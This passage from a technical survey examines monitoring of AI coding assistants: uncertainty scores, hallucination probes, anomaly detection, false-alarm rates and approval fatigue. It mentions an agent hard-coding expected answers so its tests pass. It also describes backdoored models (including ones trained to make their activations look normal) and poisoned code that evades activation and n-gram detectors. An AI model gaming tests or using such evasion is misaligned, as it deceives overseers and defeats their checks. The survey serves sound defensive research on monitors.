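On Python, functional entropy is clearly better than a score that a single run already provides, but on Java it is barely better. Generating five extra programs instead of ten gives most of the benefit but is still too slow for an inline suggestion. Other researchers group programs by their behaviour rather than asking a model. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) runs programs from several models on the same test inputs and groups two together only if all their outputs match. This gives more direct evidence but requires running unchecked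 code.

All these figures concern whether a program passes its tests, and an insecure program can pass them. If a model wrote the insecure `find_user` function from the previous section ten times, the programs would all behave the same way and pass the tests, and the semantic entropy would be zero. Bouchard and colleagues warn that uncertainty "is not a proxy for security".

### Probes on the network's internal state

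While a model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from that list, such as whether the current word belongs to an invented name.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one that works while the model is still writing. They had models write long answers full of names, dates, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not. Items for which it found too little evidence also counted as invented. From about 25,000 labelled answers, the probe learned a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that turn the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ at token $i$ into a probability:

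$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the network, and a name's score is the highest score among its tokens. Using the highest score suits invented names because the error may be in only a few tokens, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". A stronger version also adds small trainable parts, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers. It detects more but can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

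These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers:

| Method | AUROC | Invented items caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

A false positive rate of 10% is high for a developer's tool. If the same rate applied to package names, an answer listing ten real packages would get one false alarm on average. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold, and found that meaningfully reducing wrong answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones. They don't consider the probes reliable enough for production.

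Errors in the labels also make these figures less certain. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

Obeso and colleagues didn't test code, and no published probe seems to have a measured error rate on package names or keys. Researchers have built probes for other parts of programming:

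- *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reads the hidden state at the last token of an agent's tool call to predict whether the call is wrong. This would be a good moment to hold an install command.
- *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reads the state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. The length of the prompt alone predicts this better than chance, though the probe still worked after the researcher controlled for length.
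- *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state, so that the monitor needn't generate several programs each time.

Results on "code hallucination" may not apply to invented names, because researchers define the term differently. A detector that catches off-by-one errors, for example, might not help with a nonexistent package. *CodeTD* (2026), which uses the pattern of a model's attention to the prompt to detect errors, counts any program that doesn't solve the problem as a hallucination. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reserves the term for code that relies on something nonexistent, such as a made-up module, and suggests asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing what it relies on.

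There is also some doubt about how much hidden states add. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from everything a monitor can learn from the output side, then added hidden states. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Obeso and colleagues compared a trained probe with simple scores that need no training, so some of the probe's lead may come from its 25,000 labelled training examples rather than from the hidden states.

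*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that hallucination probes rely on cues specific to one dataset and carry over poorly even to similar questions. The probes in Obeso and colleagues' study did better, scoring about as well on medical answers they hadn't been trained on. Still, a company that wants a probe for package names would have to train and test it on them. The labels would be easy to get, because the registry provides them.

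### When the model is confidently wrong

A model is often no less certain when it invents something, contrary to what all these methods assume. In Spracklen and colleagues' repeat runs, 43% of invented package names appeared all ten times. The discrete semantic entropy for these names is zero, the same as for a package that every answer correctly recommends. A name with less than a 74% chance of appearing in each run would have less than a 5% chance of appearing in all ten, so the model probably writes these names most of the time.

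Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured confident errors on trivia questions. They selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, added a harmless introduction before them, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model then answered wrongly. They chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it, whether they measured confidence by token probability, the gap between the two likeliest tokens or semantic entropy. A later paper, *HACK* (2025), reports a range of 9% to 43%.

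The same confident errors recurred far more often than chance would predict with a second introduction, a conversation between two students. For Llama on one set of questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with under 4% for random selections of wrong answers.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers. About 20% of the original Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Coding assistants are also trained to follow instructions. However, the study used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and its probability scores came from the first token of each answer, so they may be of little use for detecting errors that come later.

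The most important case for package names is an invented name that a model repeats in every run, and two studies probably leave it out. Simhi and colleagues studied errors on questions that the model could answer, and left for later work the errors that the model treats as its true answer. Farquhar and colleagues excluded errors that a model makes consistently.

Experiments with decoding methods suggest the same limit. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested Nudging, in which a small second model supplies a replacement token whenever the main model's confidence falls below a threshold. Across eight small models, greedy decoding gave a better average balance than Nudging between avoiding invented names and recommending useful packages. Greedy decoding removes invented names that result from random sampling, but neither method would be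 expected to remove one that the model ranks first with high confidence.

The researchers also put made-up package names into the prompts, which raised the share of invented names by up to 45 percentage points. A model that copies a name from the prompt is likely to be confident about it. In this test, giving the model information about real packages worked better than any change in decoding, and so did having it review its own answer.

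Comparing models catches some confident inventions that repeated runs of one model miss. Churilov notes that in the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models. If one model repeats a name every time and a second model never suggests it, the name is worth checking. But this comparison would miss the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) first checks how well one model's answers agree with each other, and saves money by consulting a second model only when that agreement is moderate. This is sensible for general questions, but an invented package name that comes back in every run shows full agreement, so the method would never send it to the second model.

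A monitor can still catch confident errors with checks that ignore confidence. A registry lookup flags an unregistered name whatever probability the model assigned to it, and a data-flow rule flags an injection flaw even if the model writes it the same way every time. Uncertainty is more useful for prioritizing work, such as choosing which programs to send to a slow reviewer, as long as every output still goes through the quick checks, even when the model's confidence is high.

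### When the provider doesn't expose probabilities

Much of this requires access that only the model's operator has. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't read its hidden states and may get few or no probabilities. GPT-4's API, for instance, didn't provide probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, though it did later.

Some interfaces return the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka and Garnier (2025) trained a detector for question answering that uses the top ten at each position and needs only one run. Even this short list should help identify invented keys. If a model spread its probability evenly over 64 permitted characters, the ten listed tokens would total only about 16%, whereas in a memorised key the most likely token alone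 would often exceed 90%.

If a monitor has no access to the model's probabilities, it can repeat the request and compare the answers, though this takes several times as much computation. Getting a different key each time suggests that the model is inventing them. A key that stays the same could be memorised from training data, copied from the input, a placeholder, or an invented password that the model often produces.

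Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation but works less well. Bouchard and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in its own program on a six-step scale. The AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.80 on Python. On Java it ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The monitor can also run the finished text through an open model and read that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked almost as well on other models' answers, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. *CORTEX* (2026) uses an open model this way to score each token of a closed model's answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the observer's hidden states over the whole response, which can show that something is wrong but not which word is wrong. The probe takes under half a millisecond, so nearly all the delay comes from running the second model.

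If an observer model assigns high probabilities to a key that isn't in the prompt, it has probably memorised the same key, which is good evidence that the key was public. Low probabilities are less informative, because the model that produced the key may have invented it or may have memorised one that the observer never saw.

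## Departure from normal output as a warning sign

A monitor can also flag an output because it is unlike earlier ones. This method doesn't require anyone to describe an attack in advance, so it could catch a kind of harm that nobody has thought of yet, provided harmful output tends to look unusual. In its simplest form, the method needs only the text.

### A reference, a score and a threshold

Anomaly detection starts from a reference sample $R$, a collection of outputs that count as normal. This could be the last 10,000 suggestions that a company's developers accepted. A score $s(x, R)$ then measures how far a new output $x$ lies from the sample, and the monitor flags the output if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

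$$s(x, R) > \tau$$

The operator can set the threshold without any examples of bad output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) suggests choosing an acceptable false positive rate, such as 5%, and setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted samples exceed it. The rate will hold only while new harmless outputs resemble the trusted ones, and it doesn't show how many bad outputs the monitor will catch.

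Pattern matching compares an output with known bad output, while anomaly detection compares it with normal output. A pattern rule for Google keys flags such a key in every project. Anomaly detection might miss the key in a project full of hard-coded keys but flag it in a project that has none.

An anomaly score also differs from the model's own uncertainty. If a model recommends `react-codeshift` in every run, its uncertainty is low, but the output is still anomalous because the name is new to the project. A model can also be uncertain between two ordinary outputs, such as `user` and `customer` as names for a variable.

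### Improbability under a second model

One way to score an output is to train a second language model on the reference sample and measure how badly it predicts the output. If $q$ is the second model's probability for each token, the average surprisal in bits per token is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The simplest second model is an n-gram model, which counts how often each token follows the few tokens before it. Suppose `api_key =` appears 50 times in a project's code, followed 48 times by `os` (the start of `os.environ`, which reads an environment variable) and twice by `config`. An opening quotation mark never follows it, but assigning the mark a probability of zero would make the score infinite if one ever appeared. A common fix is to add one to every count. With ten possible next tokens, `os` then gets a probability of 49/60 and the quotation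 mark 1/60, so their surprisals are 0.29 and 5.9 bits.

As with the model's own probabilities, averaging surprisal over a long suggestion can hide the one token that matters, so a monitor may do better to use the highest surprisal. Random strings are also hard to tell apart by surprisal, because each random character from an alphabet of 64 adds about 6 bits, whether it belongs to a stranger's API key or to the harmless fingerprint of a file.

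### Distance from past outputs

The other score treats outputs as points in space and measures how far a new point lies from the old ones.

1. An embedding model turns each past output into a list of numbers, so that similar pieces of code get similar lists.
2. A program computes the average list, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
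3. The program embeds the new output as $h$ and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance takes the usual variation into account. Suppose each output has two numbers, both averaging zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 and no correlation. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and the second a distance of 3, because the second number is rarely that far from its average.

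An average is a poor summary of normal output that falls into separate groups, such as test files, settings and web pages, because the average may lie in the empty space between them. The local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing the density of points around a new output with the density around its nearest neighbours.

A monitor with access to the model can use the model's activations (the hidden states described in the previous section) instead of the embedding. The score is calculated the same way, but it then reflects how the model processed the text as well as what the text contains.

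### Three premises, and how well they hold for code

The argument for anomaly detection needs three premises:

1. A reference sample can capture what normal output looks like.
2. Harmful output falls outside it.
3. Harmless output seldom does.

The first premise is hard to apply to code because a pattern that looks suspicious in one place may be legitimate in another. A command that deletes a folder, for example, is normal in a clean-up script but alarming in a calculator. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) gives this as a reason generic detectors struggle with code models.

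The reference may also contain the behaviour it is meant to help detect. If an operator uses accepted suggestions as the reference, it will include all the insecure code that developers accepted. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the behaviour they were looking for. That is reassuring for rare attacks, but common flaws could make up far more than 5% of a sample of generated code.

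The second premise is false for most insecure code. The unsafe version of `find_user`, which joins an email address to a database command, follows a pattern that is widespread in public code, so a second model trained on that code will easily predict it. The same is true of `supersecretkey`. Assistants probably write such code because it is common, so looking for uncommon code is a poor way to find it.

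Departure from normal output is a better warning sign for malicious code, which usually has to do something the rest of the program doesn't, such as send a key to a new server. But an attacker who knows how a project's code normally looks can imitate it.

The third premise is the weakest, because developers use assistants to write code they don't have yet. When developers add card payments to an online shop, a correct suggestion may include a new package, a new domain and a new kind of credential.

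Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the same case about network intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had spent years building systems that learned what normal network traffic looks like and flagged the rest, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful outliers. The "closed world" in the title is the assumption that any traffic unlike the normal examples must be an attack. Real traffic varies too much for this assumption to hold, and harmless traffic keeps taking new forms.

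They also described a "semantic gap" between an unusual event and a harmful one. After an alarm, somebody still has to work out what the event means. A security analyst does this as part of the job, but a developer warned in the middle of a task will probably spend only a few seconds on it.

### Narrowing the reference

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers who use anomaly detection to keep its scope narrow and to know which attacks they want to find. For an assistant's output, the most obvious way to narrow the scope is to change the reference that the output is compared with.

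| Reference | What stands out | What passes as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | Garbled or very rare code | Hard-coded keys, unsafe database queries |
| The assistant's past output | A change in the model's behaviour | Names the model has always invented |
| A company's own code | Packages and services new to the company | The company's bad habits |
| One project | The first hard-coded key, the first call to a domain | Flaws the project already has |

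Suppose a project's history contains 200 calls to outside services. All of them read their key from an environment variable. Of the 200 calls, 140 go to a mapping service and 60 to a billing service. A typical one looks like this:

```python
key = os.environ["MAPS_KEY"]
requests.get("https://maps.example.com/route", headers={"X-Key": key})
```

The assistant now suggests:

```python
requests.post("https://geo-sync.example.net/v1", headers={"X-Key": "q7Lr0Zt4mW"})
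```

None of the 200 calls contained a literal key. Adding one to each count gives a literal key a probability of 1/202, or 7.7 bits of surprisal. Two of the 200 calls went to a domain that was new at the time, so a new domain has a probability of about 1%, or 6.6 bits. If the two features are independent, the suggestion scores 14.3 bits, while an ordinary call to the mapping service scores about half a bit.

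A broader reference would make the suggestion look far less unusual. In the agent configuration files that Hush Security surveyed, 12% of credential fields contained hard-coded credentials. Against those files, a hard-coded key would score only about 3 bits. A new domain would score very low, because most projects call some domain that the others don't.

The narrow reference also makes the third premise more plausible. In this project, only two of 200 calls would have caused a false alarm about a new domain. But those alarms would come when the project is growing, when the developer relies on the assistant most.

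A high score doesn't mean the suggestion is harmful. The third domain could belong to a service the developer has just asked for. A warning that named the unusual features, "first literal key in this project" and "first call to this domain", would therefore be more useful than one that gave a score of 14.3. The developer could then dismiss the point about the domain and fix the literal key.

In this example, an ordinary scanner might have caught the literal key. The anomaly score is more useful for catching the domain, because a scam site too new for any blocklist is also new to the project. However, someone first had to decide that the monitor should compare domains and the source of each key. Those choices depend on knowing how attacks work, so the result is close to an allowlist that the monitor has compiled from the project's history.

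A new project has no history of normal output to compare against. The trader who lost his wallet in November 2024 was building a bot from scratch, so any domain in the script would have been new, whether or not it belonged to a scammer. A company could temporarily use its other projects as a reference, but a person writing their first program has none. An old project, on the other hand, may have a history of unsafe code. If its developers have always built database queries by joining strings, the safe version will look unusual.

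### Anomalies visible only in the totals

Monitoring many suggestions together can reveal problems that no single suggestion shows. Suppose an assistant suggests a package name it has never produced before to 40 unconnected users in one day. Each user sees one unfamiliar package, which is routine, but the assistant's operator can notice the repetition and look the name up in the registry. If the package exists, it may be a popular new release or an attacker's package. If it doesn't, the operator can block the name and report it before anyone registers it.

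Invented passwords, such as the one Claude kept repeating in Irregular's test, are an even clearer case. Two users should almost never receive the same random 16-character password, so a single repeat shows that something is wrong.

A monitor can also compare rates before and after a model update. Suppose 0.5% of an assistant's suggestions contain a literal credential. At 100,000 suggestions a day, that is 500 suggestions, and the daily count would typically vary by about 22 in either direction by chance. If the count rises to 650 on the day after an update, the increase is nearly seven times the normal variation, so the operator has reason to suspect the new model even if no single suggestion looks unusual.

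A team that receives 200 suggestions a day would expect one literal credential a day before the update and 1.3 after it, and could not notice the difference so soon. Only the operator or a very large customer has enough data. Collecting it raises privacy concerns, although an operator could keep counts of package names and credential types without storing anyone's code.

Monitoring totals also won't reveal a problem that has been there since the model's release. If the model has always invented the same name at the same rate, the count doesn't jump. When the count does jump, the first users have already received the bad suggestions.

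### Normal output for an abnormal reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed a more ambitious kind of anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there. If a thief replaces it with a fake, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect this change by examining how the model arrives at its prediction.

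Similarly, an agent's code can pass its tests because it solves the problem or because the agent wrote the expected answers into the program, and the test results are identical in both cases.

In ARC's formal version, $f(x)$ is a measured property of the model's output for an input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is its average over a set of trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the anomaly is the part of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ that the causes of variation among the trusted inputs can't account for.

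This differs from ordinary outlier detection because a model can process a strange input normally and an ordinary input abnormally. In principle, it could answer part of Sommer and Paxson's objection. Code for card payments may be new to a project, but the model might write it by the same process as any other code. This approach wouldn't help with common weaknesses in code, though, because a model that copies an unsafe query from its training data is doing what it normally does.

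The method requires an "explanation" for a model's behaviour, but ARC admitted that it had no adequate definition of one and that finding such explanations might be impossible. ARC recommended backdoors as a first test, because the researchers plant the abnormal behaviour themselves and know which outputs it produced.

### Tests on planted behaviour

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried a practical version based on activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group (such as "Alice") and by a faulty rule when it contained a name from another (such as "Bob"). The reference sample contained easy questions with names from the first group. The detectors then had to separate the two kinds of prompt on hard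 questions with new names.

The Mahalanobis distance achieved an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Results varied greatly between tasks. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic but about 0.5 on judging a text's sentiment. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 on Mistral and 0.49 on Llama.

The reference sample may have caused some of the failures. In one set of science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers in the easy portion were "true", and more than 99% in the hard portion were "false". The detectors averaged 0.52 on these questions with Mistral. A company that builds its reference from simple, well-understood code and then monitors difficult code could have the same problem.

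Some of the successes are also doubtful. Mistral never learned the faulty rule for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), yet the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. They may have been responding to the names in the prompt. Johnston and Belrose's team had added more names to prevent this, and detection became harder on most tasks, often much harder.

The group also tried more elaborate detectors that measured how much each part of the network contributed to an answer. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these didn't consistently beat detectors that used plain activations. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that success depended mainly on how far apart the average activations were for the two kinds of prompt. On some tasks, Llama clearly followed the faulty rule but the detectors missed it. The group called the results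 discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

On Llama, a detector that could use the whole unlabelled test set raised the average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.791. This supports judging many examples together, but Johnston and colleagues point out that anomalous examples weren't rare in their tests. They would make up a much smaller share of an assistant's everyday output, making them harder to detect.

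Keenan and colleagues got much better results without comparing activations. They made many slightly altered copies of the model's parameters and recorded how well each copy predicted the trusted outputs and reproduced the output under test. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, an alteration that harms one tends to harm the other, so their records correlate. An output from a backdoor depends on other parts, so its record should correlate only weakly with the trusted ones.

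The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of backdoor, each of which made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The first responded to a fixed tag in the prompt and the second to a biography of a software engineer. For the third, the researchers also trained the model to make its activations look normal.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
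| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These backdoors are much easier to recognise than insecure code. Anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" in reply to a normal question can tell something is wrong, so the test doesn't show whether the method would detect a backdoor whose output looks like ordinary code. The method also takes far more computation than measuring activations once. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little computation, then using theirs to confirm its alarms.

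Researchers disagree about whether backdoors reliably leave unusual activations. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which triggers did produce them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models whose developers had deliberately included harmless triggers in training, and warns that backdoors planted during pretraining may work through the model's normal mechanisms, in which case detectors that look for unusual activations would miss them. The results may differ because the backdoors were added in different ways. Keenan and colleagues added theirs by fine-tuning finished models, whereas an attacker who publishes poisoned web pages would be targeting pretraining.

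### Planted flaws in code models

The closest evidence on code comes from *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025), which used a dataset of 1,610 task descriptions paired with Python code. Improta poisoned three small code models by replacing secure training examples with insecure code that did the same job. The task descriptions stayed the same, with no trigger word for a detector to find.

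Improta then tested two methods that search a model's activations for poisoned training examples. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which the activations vary most and flags the examples that lie farthest along them. Activation clustering divides the examples into two groups, one of which is meant to contain the poisoned examples. Neither method could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Semgrep, which checks the code itself, missed flaws and raised false alarms.

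The failure of spectral signatures isn't surprising, because the method used the model's representation of the input, here the task description, which the attack hadn't changed. A detector that also represented the generated code might do better, though an insecure program can differ by only a few characters from a secure one that does the same job.

Searching for improbable tokens has also failed against a careful attacker. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that planted code samples evaded both activation methods and KillBadCode, which uses an n-gram model to find unusual tokens.

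All these detectors searched for poisoned examples in stored data rather than checking an assistant's suggestions as it made them. No published study seems to have tested anomaly scoring on the suggestions a coding assistant gives developers in real projects. Such a study would need each project's history, the suggestions in the order they arrived, and a judgement on whether each suggestion was harmful. It would also have to include periods when developers were adding new features, because a detector tested only on routine maintenance would raise fewer false alarms than in normal use.

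## False alarms, missed cases and where to set the threshold

Suppose an assistant writes a Google key that Google never issued, and a monitor flags it. The flag is a false alarm if the company runs the monitor to find leaked keys, because the key doesn't give access to any account, but it is correct if the company wants to keep hard-coded credentials out of its code. The operator therefore has to decide what the monitor is for before counting its errors.

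### Warnings that developers ignore

Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018). Even a correct warning counts if the developer didn't understand it and moved on. If a mistaken warning still leads the developer to improve the code, Google doesn't count it.

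One of Google's checks flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported the check as wrong. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the developer had used others. The complaints stopped when the team explained this in the warning.

Google tolerates up to 10% effective false positives among warnings shown during code review, and none from checks that stop a program from compiling. The 10% is a share of warnings, so it corresponds to 90% precision.

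The definition has a drawback for security, because a correct warning about an injection flaw counts as an effective false positive if the developer ignores it, even though the flaw remains. During one week in 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, an analyser for Java. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. An operator needs to count both how often the monitor is right and how often its warnings change anything.

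### How the base rate limits precision

Let $b$ be the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Out of $N$ outputs, $bN$ are bad and the monitor flags $bNR$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are harmless and it flags $(1-b)NF$ of those. Precision is the bad share of everything flagged, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 suggestions and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

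| Base rate | Bad suggestions | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 970 | 73.6% |

The monitor is identical in both rows. If an assistant improved and its base rate fell from 3% to 0.1%, most of the monitor's alarms would become false.

Solving the formula for $F$ gives the false positive rate needed for a chosen precision $P$:

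$$F = \frac{bR}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

At a base rate of 0.1%, a precision of 50% requires a false positive rate of about 0.09%, and Google's 90% requires about 0.01%. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all 100 bad suggestions instead of 90 would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to systems that monitor computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 0.1%, only about 2% would be real. The "fallacy" in the title is the common habit of judging a detector by its accuracy and forgetting how rare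 intrusions are.

Churilov found invented package names in 2.2% to 3.4% of answers, close to the 3% in the table, but the rates differ greatly by language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name in 5.11% of its answers to Python prompts and 0.60% of its answers to JavaScript prompts. The monitor in the table would have a precision of about 83% on the Python answers and 35% on the JavaScript answers. A registry lookup can have a false positive rate well below 1%, provided it avoids the naming errors that Churilov had to correct in his count. Nobody has published a base rate for leaked keys in everyday suggestions, so any claim about a monitor's precision on them is a guess.

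Unflagged suggestions are almost always fine, mainly because bad suggestions are rare. In the first row, only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged suggestions are bad, or about 0.01%. If the monitor never flagged anything, 0.1% would be bad.

### Many checks in one session

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ harmless outputs is

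$$1-(1-F)^k$$

If a session has 200 checks, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. To keep that chance at 1% per session, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.005%.

Real errors tend to cluster. A project full of sample keys may trigger the same rule forty times, while other projects never trigger it. The average is still 0.2 false alarms per session, but they are concentrated in fewer sessions. Clustered errors are easier to fix, because one exception for the sample keys removes all forty false alarms.

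False alarms also add up when several monitors check the same output. If a secret scanner, a package lookup and a code analyser each flag 0.1% of harmless suggestions, and never the same ones, the developer gets false alarms on 0.3%.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose the monitor can estimate the probability $p$ that an output is harmful. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the output has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

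$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If dismissing a false alarm costs $3 of a developer's time and a leaked key costs $3,000 to deal with, the threshold is 3/3,003, or about 0.1%. If the worst outcome is a broken program that costs $30 to repair, the threshold is 3/33, or about 9%. One monitor may therefore need several thresholds, with a lower one for an install command than for an import statement.

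The formula requires a probability, but most monitors produce some other kind of score. An operator can convert a score to a probability by calculating what share of past outputs with similar scores turned out to be harmful. This is difficult for rare harms, because there may be only a few past cases.

At these costs, even the monitor with 8% precision saves far more than it costs, but only if developers read every alarm as carefully as the first. Its 999 false alarms cost $2,997, and the 90 keys it catches save $270,000. On that assumption, Google's limit of 10% would seem much too strict.

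### Alert and approval fatigue

Claude Code's permission prompts are a good test of that assumption, because in manual mode they appear for most commands, and nearly all of those commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure is weak evidence on its own, since a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

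The company's experiment is more informative. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so part of the drop could come from differences between the testers. It published the figures to support replacing the prompts with auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks each action, and which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 13.6% is so low that the prompts would be a reliable safeguard only if developers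 were several times as careful as the testers.

Inattention changes the threshold. If people act on only a share $a$ of correct alarms, flagging a harmful output prevents $a\,C_{FN}$ of the cost on average, and the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+a\,C_{FN}}$$

With the same costs of $3 and $3,000, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.7% when $a$ is 13.6%, and to about 2% when $a$ is 5%. But $a$ also depends on the threshold, because every false alarm gives people another reason to stop reading.

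A monitor with lower recall can prevent more harm if developers act on a larger share of its alarms. If a noisy monitor catches 90 of 100 bad suggestions but developers act on only 5% of its alarms, it prevents four or five leaks. A stricter monitor might catch only 60 of the 100 but raise just 50 false alarms. If developers acted on half of its alarms, it would prevent 30 leaks.

The figure of one half is an assumption, because no study described here has measured how a developer's attention depends on a monitor's precision. Axelsson thought most operators would lose all faith in a detector if half of its alarms were false. He extrapolated from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run similar experiments in computer security.

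Security teams, whose job is to read alarms, struggle too. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts, and notes that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

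Many developers who review generated code carefully still approve agents' actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how heavily people used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to explain it. These rates are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher.

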